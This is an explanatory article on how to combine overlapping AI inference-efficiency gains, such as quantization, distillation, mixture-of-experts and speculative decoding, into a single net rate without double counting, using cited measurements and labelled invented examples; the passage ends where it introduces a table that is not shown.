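# How to combine overlapping AI efficiency gains into one net rate of progress without counting any gain twice

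## What is being combined, and how a gain gets counted twice

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that a computer must store and read whenever the model runs. Running a model at a given level of performance has become much cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that, among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

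Many techniques contribute to this fall. A forecaster who wants to know when some capability will fit on a laptop, or cost a tenth of what it does today, often lists these techniques, looks up how much each one saves, and multiplies the savings together. The result is usually too large because the savings overlap. The forecaster needs the net rate, which is the yearly factor by which the resource needed for a fixed capability falls when every cause is included and counted only once.

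### The six techniques

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. A hypothetical model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantized model may also run faster if the chip has special instructions for the smaller numbers or if fetching data from memory limits its speed. *ML-SpecQD* (2025) lists lower accuracy as the drawback.

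In distillation, a large model (the teacher) supplies the training material for a small model (the student). The student then performs better than a model of its size would after ordinary training, so a given score needs fewer parameters.

Sparsity can mean pruning a model or using only part of it for each token. Pruning sets individual weights to zero or removes whole layers and channels. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that scattered zeros save storage but speed up the model only in some circumstances, while removing whole structures speeds it up on ordinary hardware. A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its weights but uses only a few blocks of them, called "experts", for each token. The larger model in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, about 3%. This saves a great deal of computation, but the computer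 still has to store all 1.6 trillion.

Attention is the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens to produce the next one. The model stores their keys and values in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. It reads this cache again for each new token. Redesigned attention shares cache entries between parts of the network, merges the entries of several tokens, or reads only the most relevant ones. At a million tokens, DeepSeek's larger V4 model needs a tenth of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

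Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model checks the guesses in parallel, which takes less time than producing the tokens one by one. *SpecKV* (2026) credits Leviathan, Chen and their colleagues with the method and with the guarantee that it does not reduce output quality. The method saves only time, and the draft model takes up extra memory.

Reasoning gains come from models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. This lets a smaller model reach a score that used to take a bigger one, by generating more tokens. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, with 284 billion parameters, performs comparably to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget, but it does worse on tests of knowledge. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more to run through a benchmark.

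These techniques tend to be used together. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses all six, combining a mixture of experts with redesigned attention, a 4-bit KV cache, speculative decoding, distillation and adjustable reasoning effort. However, research papers often report a separate gain for each technique, meaning the factor it saves when tested alone against a stated baseline (the model, number format, software and hardware used for comparison). Someone who runs the finished model gets the joint gain, which is the factor measured when the techniques work together. The overlap is the amount by which the joint gain falls short of the product of the separate gains. Gains that overlap are sub-multiplicative. A few pairs are super-multiplicative, meaning that their joint gain exceeds the product of their separate gains.

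### Rates, halving times and how the error grows

If a resource falls by a factor r every year, then after t years the capability needs 1/r^t of what it needed at the start. The same rate can be written as a halving time:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln r

A gain of 2x a year corresponds to a halving time of 12 months, 3x to about 7.6 months, 4x to 6 months and 10x to 3.6 months.

The conversion makes published figures easy to compare, even when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, lines up three: a halving time of 8 months from the research organisation Epoch AI, a guess of about 4x a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about 3x a year from Gundlach and colleagues. As halving times, these are 8, 6 and 7.6 months. The numbers are close, but the first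 two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one.

Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so it is often simpler to work in logarithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts one of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, 3.22x a year, to its natural logarithm, 1.17 a year. The 90% interval, 1.54x to 6.75x, is lopsided around 3.22x, but in logarithms it runs from 0.43 to 1.91, with 1.17 in the middle.

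Yearly gains that don't overlap can be multiplied, but their halving times can't be added or averaged. Gundlach and colleagues split the falling price of open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) into about 1.3x a year from cheaper hardware and about 3x a year from algorithms, equivalent to halving times of 32 months and 7.6 months. Multiplying the yearly gains gives 3.9x a year (in natural logarithms, 0.26 + 1.10 = 1.36), or a combined halving time of 6.1 months. This doesn't count the hardware gain twice, because they obtained the 3x by dividing the hardware trend out of the price trend.

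There is rarely any guarantee that the gains from different techniques don't overlap, so multiplying them can count the same gain twice. Suppose one technique, tested alone, cuts the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 2 each year, and another, also tested alone, cuts it by a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives a factor of 6, but used together the techniques cut compute by only a factor of 4 each year, because the weaker one adds just a factor of 1.33 on top of the stronger one.

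| Years (invented case) | Product of separate gains, 6x a year | Joint gain, 4x a year | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6x | 4x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 36x | 16x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 216x | 64x | 3.4x |
| 5 | 7,776x | 1,024x | 7.6x |

The overestimate grows by a factor of 1.5 every year. After one year it could be mistaken for noise, and the two rates look even closer when expressed as halving times of 4.6 and 6 months. But after three years, a capability that needs 216 gigabytes today would need 3.4 gigabytes, while a forecast that multiplies the overlapping gains would put it at 1 gigabyte. That difference could determine whether it runs on a cheap phone.

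The error is smaller in forecasts of dates. At 4x a year, the 216-fold saving takes 3.9 years instead of 3. The true wait is about 29% longer than forecast (ln 6 / ln 4 ≈ 1.29), however distant the target.

### Ways to count a gain twice

The most mechanical overlap occurs when two techniques save the same resource. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model takes 10 seconds to answer and spends 8 of them fetching weights from memory. Quantization cuts the 8 seconds to 2, so the answer takes 4 seconds, a 2.5x gain on its own. Speculative decoding halves the number of fetches, so the 8 seconds become 4 and the answer takes 6, a gain of about 1.7x on its own. With both, fetching takes 1 second and the answer takes 3. The joint gain is 3.3x, less than the 4.2x product of the separate gains, because neither technique shortens the other 2 seconds, which become a larger share of the total as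 fetching time shrinks.

*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, roughly sorts techniques into two groups, which helps to find gains that might overlap. Techniques in the first group, such as distillation, mixture-of-experts and pruning, reduce the number of parameters a model uses per token. Those in the second, such as speculative decoding and shared attention keys, reduce the cost per parameter. Two techniques from the same group should be checked for overlap before their gains are multiplied, though multiplying them is sometimes correct. For example, the size of a KV cache is the bytes per entry, times the number of entries, times the number of layers that keep their own cache, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* treats these as three multiplicative dimensions. Halving both the bytes per entry and the number of those layers cuts the cache to a quarter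 of its size, but only a test can show whether the model is still as good.

Two techniques that work quite differently can also improve the same capability. Distillation and reasoning both let a small model answer questions that it used to get wrong. In another invented example, a small model fails 40 questions out of 100. Distillation alone fixes 20 of them and reasoning alone fixes 20, but 12 questions are on both lists, so together they fix 28, not 40. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed many improvements of this kind and gave each a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the improved method could cut training compute while keeping performance the same. Most of the gains were above 5. They noted that the combined effect of the improvements was unclear, and they could not measure it because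 they relied on other people's published results.

The effect can also run the other way. A commenter on Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* observed that some training data would be useless without RLVR, a method that trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. Tested alone, such data would show no gain.

Forecasters who start from a published trend can make a different mistake, which is adding a technique the trend already includes. *The Price of Progress* puts algorithmic progress at 3x a year and cautions in a footnote that this could include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues also count quantization in their analysis of inference prices. Adding distillation to the 3x is therefore wrong, and the error may be large. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main explanation for the 3x. If it explained all of it,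 multiplying by distillation again would give 9x.

The same mistake can happen with a single model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has a global KV cache (the part that covers the whole text) about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, a reduction that combines redesigned attention with 4-bit storage. On its own, 4-bit storage nearly halves the main part of the cache. A forecaster who lists "new cache design, 4x" and "4-bit cache, 2x" as separate gains gets 8x, which counts the 4-bit storage twice. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a cache about 2% the size of a common 16-bit design's, but that 2% already includes a near-halving from 8-bit storage, so listing 8-bit storage separately would count it twice too.

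Lastly, one gain can be counted as both software and hardware progress. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains Amodei's 4x. In one of his two hypothetical examples, a company gets 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to connect, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers could fairly call that a 1.5x software gain. But a forecaster who multiplies it by the full growth in chips counts it twice, because the chips ran at 60% of their theoretical speed both before the expansion and after the recovery. In the other example, a new chip can handle numbers with fewer bits, staff adapt the model to use them, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. That saving is already counted as an improvement in the chip. Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and his reading of Amodei is a guess, but this double counting is an error whether or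 not Amodei made it.

DeepSeek's V4 models store their expert weights in 4 bits. On current chips, the resulting calculations have the same peak speed as with 8 bits, but future hardware could in theory make them a third more efficient. When such chips arrive, one forecaster might credit the gain to the model, because it already used 4-bit weights, and another might credit it to the chip. Either is fine as long as the gain is counted only once.

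Treating a one-off gain as a yearly rate is a related error that can do as much damage as double counting. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights saves a factor of 4 once. Another factor of 4 leads to 1 bit per weight, which Byrnes takes to be the floor. If a forecaster saw the first step happen within a year and recorded it as "4x a year", the forecast would reach that floor after two years and fall to an impossible quarter of a bit per weight after three.

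One-off gains can still produce a steady net rate if new ones keep appearing. Distillation is harder to classify, because the commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that it could keep giving such large improvements once it had been invented. Byrnes had already argued that each new generation of large models makes better small ones possible, because the small models learn from the large ones. That seems right, but it means that anyone who enters distillation as a yearly rate is also assuming that the largest models will keep improving at the same pace.

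## Fix the quantity, the capability level and the baseline

Quantization can cut the memory needed for a model's weights to a quarter. A mixture of experts that uses a quarter of its weights for each token cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter. Multiplying the two gains gives 16, but no resource has fallen by a factor of 16, because one gain is in memory and the other is in arithmetic. A forecaster therefore has to choose one resource and restate every gain in terms of it before combining them.

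### Seven measures of size and cost

Total parameters are all the weights a model contains, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. In a dense model, which has no experts to choose between, the two are equal. Memory, in bytes, covers the weights, the KV cache and anything else that must be loaded, such as a draft model. Arithmetic per token is the number of multiplications and additions, which researchers usually report in FLOPs (floating-point operations). It depends mostly on the active parameters.

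Delay per token is how long a user waits for the next token, while cost per token is what it costs to run the hardware to produce one. One can change without the other because a chip can serve many users at once. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second. It handles 100 examples a second, but each user still waits the full second. Cost per task is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens used to complete the task, including failed attempts.

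Dehghani's team at Google showed that different efficiency measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of weights at every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but inefficient by amount of arithmetic. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, needs many parameters to reach its quality but does well on arithmetic and speed.

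The table below shows how each of the six techniques changes each quantity, with sparsity split into pruning and mixture of experts. Most rows compare a model with and without the technique. The mixture-of-experts row compares the model with a dense model of the same total size, and the distillation row compares it with a larger, ordinarily trained model with the same score.

| Technique | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory (bytes) | Arithmetic per token | Delay per token | Cost per token | Cost per task |
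|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | same | same | lower | same | usually lower | usually lower | usually lower |
| Distillation | lower | lower | lower | lower | lower | lower | usually lower |
| Pruning | lower | lower | lower | lower | varies | varies | varies |
| Mixture of experts | same | lower | same | lower | usually lower | usually lower | usually lower |
| Redesigned attention | about the same | about the same | lower | same or lower | usually lower | usually lower | usually lower |
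| Speculative decoding | higher | higher | higher | higher | usually lower | varies | varies |
| Reasoning | same | same | higher | slightly higher | slightly higher | slightly higher | usually higher |

Because quantization cuts bytes and not parameters, a shrink rate has to say which of the two it means.

Speculative decoding adds arithmetic as well as memory, because the large model checks guesses that it then rejects. With a single user, this extra work adds little to the cost per token, since the chip would otherwise be idle until data arrived. With many users, the chip may already be busy, and speculative decoding can then raise the cost per token.

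The reasoning row compares the same model with and without reasoning. If reasoning lets a smaller model replace a larger one, the entries for parameters and memory become "lower".

Holding quality fixed also changes the memory entry in the mixture-of-experts row from "same" to "higher". A dense model of the same total size uses all its weights for every token and generally performs better, so a mixture of experts needs more total parameters to match it. *EfficientLLM* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 pairings of models and techniques and found that mixtures of experts reduced arithmetic and improved accuracy but took 40% more memory. Every technique tested improved at least one measure and worsened another.

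### A mixture of experts on two small computers

A technique's apparent savings can depend on the quantity measured and what the technique is compared with. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE with three dense models on an Apple laptop and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board with 8 GB of memory. All four used the same 4-bit format and software.

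| Model | Active / total parameters (billions) | File size (GB) | Laptop, tokens per second | Board, tokens per second | Board, peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.81 | 127.4 | 33.4 | 1.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.99 | 88.0 | 24.6 | 2.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.71 | 59.9 | 15.4 | 3.44 |
| OLMoE | 1.3 / 6.9 | 4.21 | 114.5 | 22.9 | 8.01 |

OLMoE has about as many active parameters as Llama, but it was 10% slower on the laptop and 31% slower on the board, where it also used 2.1 times the energy per token and over four times the memory. Compared with Gemma, OLMoE was 1.9 times as fast on the laptop and 1.5 times as fast on the board, with a file 2.5 times the size. Neither comparison shows a gain at fixed capability, because the study matched models by size rather than by score, though someone could quote either one as "the effect of mixture-of-experts".

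Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that on hardware limited by memory speed, the resources needed for inference scale with total parameters, not active ones. This is clearly true of memory use, but it seems too strong for speed, given their own numbers. On the board, multiplying each dense model's speed by its file size gives 24 to 27 GB a second. At that rate, a dense model with OLMoE's 4.21 GB file would produce about 6 tokens a second, whereas OLMoE produced 22.9.

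*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that speed depends on the number of active parameters, but that routing (choosing which experts to use) adds substantial overhead while the model generates text. On the Jetson board, routing took under 9% of the computing time in the mixture-of-experts blocks. The overhead evidently depends on the machine, so a forecast of delay or cost has to specify which machine it covers.

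### What has to stay fixed

To hold capability constant, the forecaster needs to fix the task set, the pass mark, the context length, the number of simultaneous users and the permitted loss of quality.

The task set matters because a smaller model rarely falls behind by the same amount on every task. For DeepSeek's two V4 models, reasoning tests and knowledge tests would lead to different estimates of how small a model can be and still reach a given capability level.

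A pass mark needs a scoring procedure as well as a number. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024. Below 512 tokens, most answers were cut off before they were finished. In another test, Verma scored a single set of outputs with three rules for finding the final answer and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. A forecaster who compares an old model's score from one test set-up with a new model's score from another could mistake differences like these for years of progress.

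A gain measured at one capability level does not necessarily carry over to another. Dehghani and colleagues point out that one method may reach a given quality twice as fast as its rival but reach a slightly higher quality more slowly, or never.

Context length changes the comparison even between the same two models. On the laptop, OLMoE was 11% slower than Llama with prompts of up to about 100 words but 4% slower with prompts of 1,000 to 1,500 words, because the longer text slowed Llama more. The gain from redesigned attention depends especially on context length, because most of its saving is in the KV cache, which hardly matters for a short text.

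The number of requests a chip handles at once can reverse a ranking of model designs. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* measured how often a chip found the data it needed in its fast on-chip memory. With few requests at a time, the rate was 25.6% for mixture-of-experts models and 44.6% for dense models. With 128 requests at a time, the rate for mixture-of-experts models rose to 43.2%, which was higher than the dense models' rate at that load.

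A small permitted loss of quality is easy to overlook, but it makes an efficiency gain look larger than it would be at fixed quality. Yuan and colleagues found that 4-bit weights cut memory use by up to a factor of 3.9, while the average task score fell by 3–5%. One 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.4719 to 0.4361. If recovering the lost score required a model 15% larger (an invented figure), the gain at fixed quality would be 3.9 / 1.15, or about 3.4.

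A usable specification, with invented figures, might be the bytes of memory needed to score 90% on GSM8K, with a tolerance of one percentage point, one user at a time, a context of 4,000 tokens and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. This shortens the list of gains to combine. Quantization, distillation and pruning can all reduce the memory needed, and redesigned attention can reduce it a little. Speculative decoding increases it, and so does a mixture of experts if it needs more total parameters. Reasoning reduces it only if it allows a smaller model to reach 90% within the token limit.

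### Gains that change with scale

Even with all this fixed, a technique may not have a single gain. It may save a factor of 3 for a small model and a factor of 30 for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a separate paper from *The Price of Progress* with some of the same researchers, deal with this by turning the compute-equivalent gain into a function, f(C):

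the new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C

A published gain of "3x" is the value of this function at one particular C. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) suggests comparing the new method with the old one at a baseline amount of compute and again at a larger amount. In its terms, an advance is compute-independent if it helps about equally at both levels, and compute-dependent if it does little or even hurts at the lower level but helps a lot at the higher one.

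Writing the gain as a function also corrects the rule for multiplying. Suppose one improvement, with gain f₁, replaces the old method, and a further improvement, with gain f₂, is then measured on top of it. The total gain is

f₁(C) × f₂(C / f₁(C))

The second improvement's saving must be measured at the smaller amount of compute that remains after the first. For example, if the first improvement gives a 10x saving at 10²² operations, it reduces the compute needed to 10²¹. If the second gives 5x at 10²² but only 3x at 10²¹, the total saving is 30x, while multiplying the two values at 10²² gives 50x. This error can occur even if the techniques don't interfere with each other.

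Gundlach's team found a large effect of this kind when they compared Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network. They trained small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how prediction error fell as training compute (C) rose. After they subtracted the error that no model can remove, the remaining error fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get the remaining error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5.

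### One series of models, 63% and 0%

Gundlach and colleagues then consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before, in line with the growth of real training budgets. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models have a constant 2x gain over dense Transformers, which is a growth rate of 0% a year.

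An invented example with simpler numbers shows how this happens. Each year, a developer trains the same design with four times the previous year's compute. The design's efficiency gain over a dense Transformer is always 2x, but its gain over an LSTM grows with the cube root of compute.

| Year (invented case) | Compute of the new model | Dense Transformer needs | LSTM needs | Gain over dense Transformer | Gain over LSTM |
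|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 2x | 20x |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 127 | 2x | 32x |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 806 | 2x | 50x |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 5,120 | 2x | 80x |

Nobody invents anything between year 0 and year 3. The new model improves each year only because it gets four times as much compute. A dense Transformer benefits from extra compute at the same pace, so it also needs four times as much each year to keep up, and the ratio of its compute to the new model's stays at 2. An LSTM benefits less from each increase. It needs about 6.3 times as much compute each year to keep up, so its ratio grows by a factor of about 6.3 / 4, or 59% a year. On a chart, this growth would look like steady progress from new algorithms.

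With the real exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to K^(0.093/0.067), or about K^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute K, so the gain grows as K^0.39. Gundlach's team assumes training budgets grow 4.1x a year. If the Transformer's budget grows at that rate, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 73% a year. If the LSTM's budget does instead, the gain grows 48% a year. The published 63% lies between these, and the rounded exponents do not reproduce it exactly.

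The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The experiments used tiny models, and the yearly figure is extrapolated from them to compute budgets many orders of magnitude larger. The paper estimates a total gain of 3,360x by 2023, but in its sensitivity test, changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction moved that estimate to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x.

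The 0% is also less certain than it seems, because Gundlach's team did not train any mixtures of experts and took the constant 2x from other papers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute, and predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10²² operations for a model that activates 3.1% of its parameters. Forethought's August 2026 essay, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites another paper's estimate of 20x at 10²⁰ operations. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both imply that even measurements against a dense-Transformer baseline would show yearly "progress" from scaling up one invention.

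### Choosing the baseline

In the invented case, the net rate for a fixed capability is zero, whichever baseline the forecaster prefers. Reaching the year-0 model's performance takes 1 unit of compute in year 0 and still takes 1 unit in year 3. The 59% appears only because each year's gain is measured at a higher level of performance.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of algorithmic progress: a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and a rise in the capability reached with a given amount of training compute. The net rate measures the first. The gain over LSTMs in the table measures neither, because both the compute and the capability change every year.

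Moving from LSTMs to Transformers was therefore a one-off gain for any fixed capability, and its size depended on how demanding the capability was. If a gain grows with scale, a measurement from the largest models will usually be too big for a forecast about a small model on a phone. Forethought shows how large the difference can be, using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

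The sensible baseline is the best method already in use for models of the relevant size when the forecast starts. For a forecast that starts in 2026, that rules out LSTMs. If the starting model is a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek's V4 models are, it also rules out dense Transformers, and switching to a mixture of experts cannot count as a future gain.

A forecaster can still use a gain published against an older baseline if they can convert it. In year 2 of the invented case, the new model has a gain of 50x over an LSTM, and a dense Transformer with the same performance has a gain of about 25x. Dividing 50 by 25 gives the new model's gain over the dense Transformer, about 2x. Both gains must be measured at the same level of performance.

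The resource may also need converting. A compute-equivalent gain is a saving in training compute, so it cannot be used directly in a forecast of memory. Under the common rule that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion, the number of parameters rises with the square root of compute. A 4x compute-equivalent gain would then correspond to a model with half the parameters. This is only a rough guide, because many developers train small models on far more data than the rule recommends.

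The implications of scale-dependence for future gains at a fixed budget are less clear. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that scaling up a handful of inventions may explain much of the measured gain, and adds that better data may explain most of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. In this model, once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until compute catches up.

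But the same paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets kept growing, and they might have found better methods for small budgets if compute had been scarce. If so, the slow progress measured at small scale partly reflects researchers' focus on large budgets, and forecasters should be wary of treating it as an upper limit.

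## Find the gains that save the same bytes or the same seconds

To produce a token, a chip works through the model's layers, fetching the weights and the KV cache from memory while it does arithmetic on the data that has already arrived. The slower of these two jobs sets how long the pass takes, so speeding up the faster one saves nothing. A forecaster can therefore predict many overlaps in delay or cost per token by working out which job each technique shortens, and whether that job is still the slower one after the other techniques are applied.

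### A formula for the time per token

A chip usually handles several users' requests in one pass, and their number is the batch size. For a batch of N users:

time per token = max[(W + N × C) / B, N × k × a] / g

W is the bytes of weights the chip reads in a pass, C is the bytes of KV cache it reads for each user, and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The arithmetic for one token takes time a. In each pass, the model processes k tokens per user and keeps g of them, and both numbers are 1 in ordinary generation. The result is each user's delay. Dividing it by N gives the chip time per token, which largely determines the cost.

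One read of the weights serves every user, but each user has a separate cache. Reading the weights therefore takes most of the reading time when there are few users and their texts are short, and reading the cache takes a larger share as users are added or texts get longer.

| Technique | Change to the formula |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | W falls to about a quarter |
| Redesigned attention, or a cache with fewer bits | C falls |
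| Mixture of experts | a falls, and W falls if the pass processes few tokens |
| Speculative decoding | k and g rise, and drafting adds some time |
| Distillation into a smaller model | W and a fall, and usually C |

The most common kind of 4-bit quantization leaves *a* unchanged, because the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before calculating. Reasoning mostly changes how many tokens a task takes, so it hardly appears in the formula.

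*MoESD* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a pass memory-bound if fetching data takes longer than the arithmetic, and compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer. In a real pass, the layers run one after another, and each part can have its own limit. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) notes that with very long texts, attention makes up most of the work and keeps it memory-bound even for large batches. A more exact formula would take the longer of the two times for each part of the model and add them up.

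### Savings on different parts of a sum

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip with 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth reads 16 GB of weights and 4 GB of cache for each token, and that arithmetic never limits its speed.

| Invented case A | Reading weights | Reading cache | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 ms | 4 ms | 20 ms | 1x |
| 4-bit weights | 4 ms | 4 ms | 8 ms | 2.5x |
| Cache eight times smaller | 16 ms | 0.5 ms | 16.5 ms | 1.21x |
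| Both | 4 ms | 0.5 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.44x |

The separate gains multiply to 3.03x, less than the combined gain, so the pair is super-multiplicative. The smaller cache saves 3.5 ms with or without quantization, but quantization cuts the total from 20 ms to 8 ms, so the same saving is a larger share of the time and amounts to a gain of 1.78x.

This always happens when two techniques shorten different parts of a sum. If one removes a fraction p of the baseline time and the other removes a fraction q from a different part, then

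joint gain = 1 / (1 − p − q)

product of separate gains = 1 / (1 − p − q + pq)

The product is always the smaller number because its denominator is larger. Here p is 0.6 and q is 0.175, so the product's denominator is 0.33 and the other is 0.225.

Two techniques that shorten the same part have the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of quantization and speculative decoding. In both cases, it is safest to change the terms first and then calculate the total time once. Multiplying factors works within a term (half the bits per entry and a quarter of the entries make a cache one-eighth the size), but not across the whole sum.

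### Techniques that use the same idle arithmetic

The second invented case has 32 users. Reading the weights takes 16 ms and the arithmetic takes 5.12 ms, or 0.16 ms per user. The time spent on the cache and on drafting is small enough to ignore.

With 4-bit weights, reading takes 4 ms instead of 16 ms. The arithmetic still takes 5.12 ms and is now slower than the reading, so the gain is 16 / 5.12, or 3.1x. Speculative decoding that checks 4 tokens and keeps 3 raises the arithmetic to 20.48 ms per pass, or 6.83 ms per token kept, for a gain of 2.3x. With both techniques, reading takes 4 ms but the arithmetic still takes 20.48 ms per pass, so the joint gain is also 2.3x. Multiplying the separate gains would give 7.3x.

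Speculative decoding and quantization both depend on the time the chip spends waiting for data. In the original 16 ms, the chip could process 100 tokens but has only 32 to work on. Speculative decoding gives it 128, slightly more than it can process in that time. Quantization shortens the wait, so the chip has time for only 25 tokens, fewer than the 32 it already had.

This system would run fastest with 4-bit weights alone. Adding speculative decoding raises the time per token from 5.12 to 6.83 ms, so a sensible operator would leave it off and keep the 3.1x speedup.

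The outcome depends heavily on the number of users:

| Users (invented case B) | 4-bit weights alone | Speculative decoding alone | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x | 3x | 12x | 12x |
| 8 | 4x | 3x | 9.4x | 12x |
| 32 | 3.1x | 2.3x | 2.3x | 7.3x |
| 128 | 1x | 0.75x | 0.75x | 0.75x |

Multiplying the gains is correct when serving one user, which leaves much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity idle. It is also correct when serving 128 users, but there is nothing left to gain at that load.

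Batching and speculative decoding both use idle arithmetic capacity. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out that the gain from speculative decoding is therefore limited by how much capacity is idle, and that larger batches leave less of it. A forecaster who lists "larger batches" and "speculative decoding" as separate savings in cost per token may be counting the same spare capacity twice.

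### Measured gains from 4-bit weights

Published timings broadly follow the formula. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public measurements of models with 9 to 20 billion parameters. With one user on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, 4-bit weights raised the speed of Qwen2.5-14B from 46.3 to 98.0 tokens a second, a gain of 2.12x. The gain is below 4x because attention, cache reads and the conversion back to 16 bits don't shrink.

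The same model's gain was 1.64x with a 30,720-token prompt. Kadvani and colleagues attribute the drop to the arithmetic of processing a long prompt. The cache probably also contributes, since it grows with the text and stays at 16 bits.

Large batches remove almost all of the speedup from 4-bit weights. For Gemma 3 12B on the newer H100 chip, 4-bit weights cut the time for one request from 3.73 to 2.73 seconds (1.37x), but the time for a batch of 256 only from 14.07 to 13.81 seconds (1.02x). These figures cover one model and come from one source, but *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own tests of low-bit weights, where the advantage was smaller at a batch size of 64 and gone by 256.

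Quantizing the activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) as well as the weights can also speed up the arithmetic, if the chip supports it, but this helps mainly with large batches. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B on a B200, a later Nvidia chip, and measured a 2.2x speedup over 16 bits with large batches but little or no improvement with small ones. The software it used was not tuned for small batches, but the formula predicts little benefit there from faster arithmetic anyway. So "4-bit quantization, about 2x" can describe a gain with either small or large batches, and multiplying the two would credit a system with a 4x gain that it doesn't reach at any batch size.

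### Speculative decoding with 4-bit weights

The clash in case B also appears in measurements, even with a single user. In *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined quantized Llama-3 models with EAGLE-2, a drafting method that proposes a tree of possible continuations. The large model checks the whole tree at once. In most parts of the model, checking a tree of 60 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as serving 60 users at once.

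On an A100, checking a 60-token tree with the 16-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass of that version. With the 4-bit version, checking took 1.8 times as long as its own ordinary pass. Quantization hardly changed the number of guesses the model accepted, so the extra checking time cuts the gain from speculative decoding by at least a third (1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67), before counting drafting time. Drafting also takes a larger share of the time, because quantization speeds up the main model but not the draft model.

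On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, adding EAGLE-2 to the 4-bit 8-billion-parameter model was no faster than using the better of the two techniques alone. The combination still helped on the A100, and Zhang's team found that the drafting method made a large difference. The table shows the average speeds they measured for Llama-3-70B, with 4-bit weights throughout.

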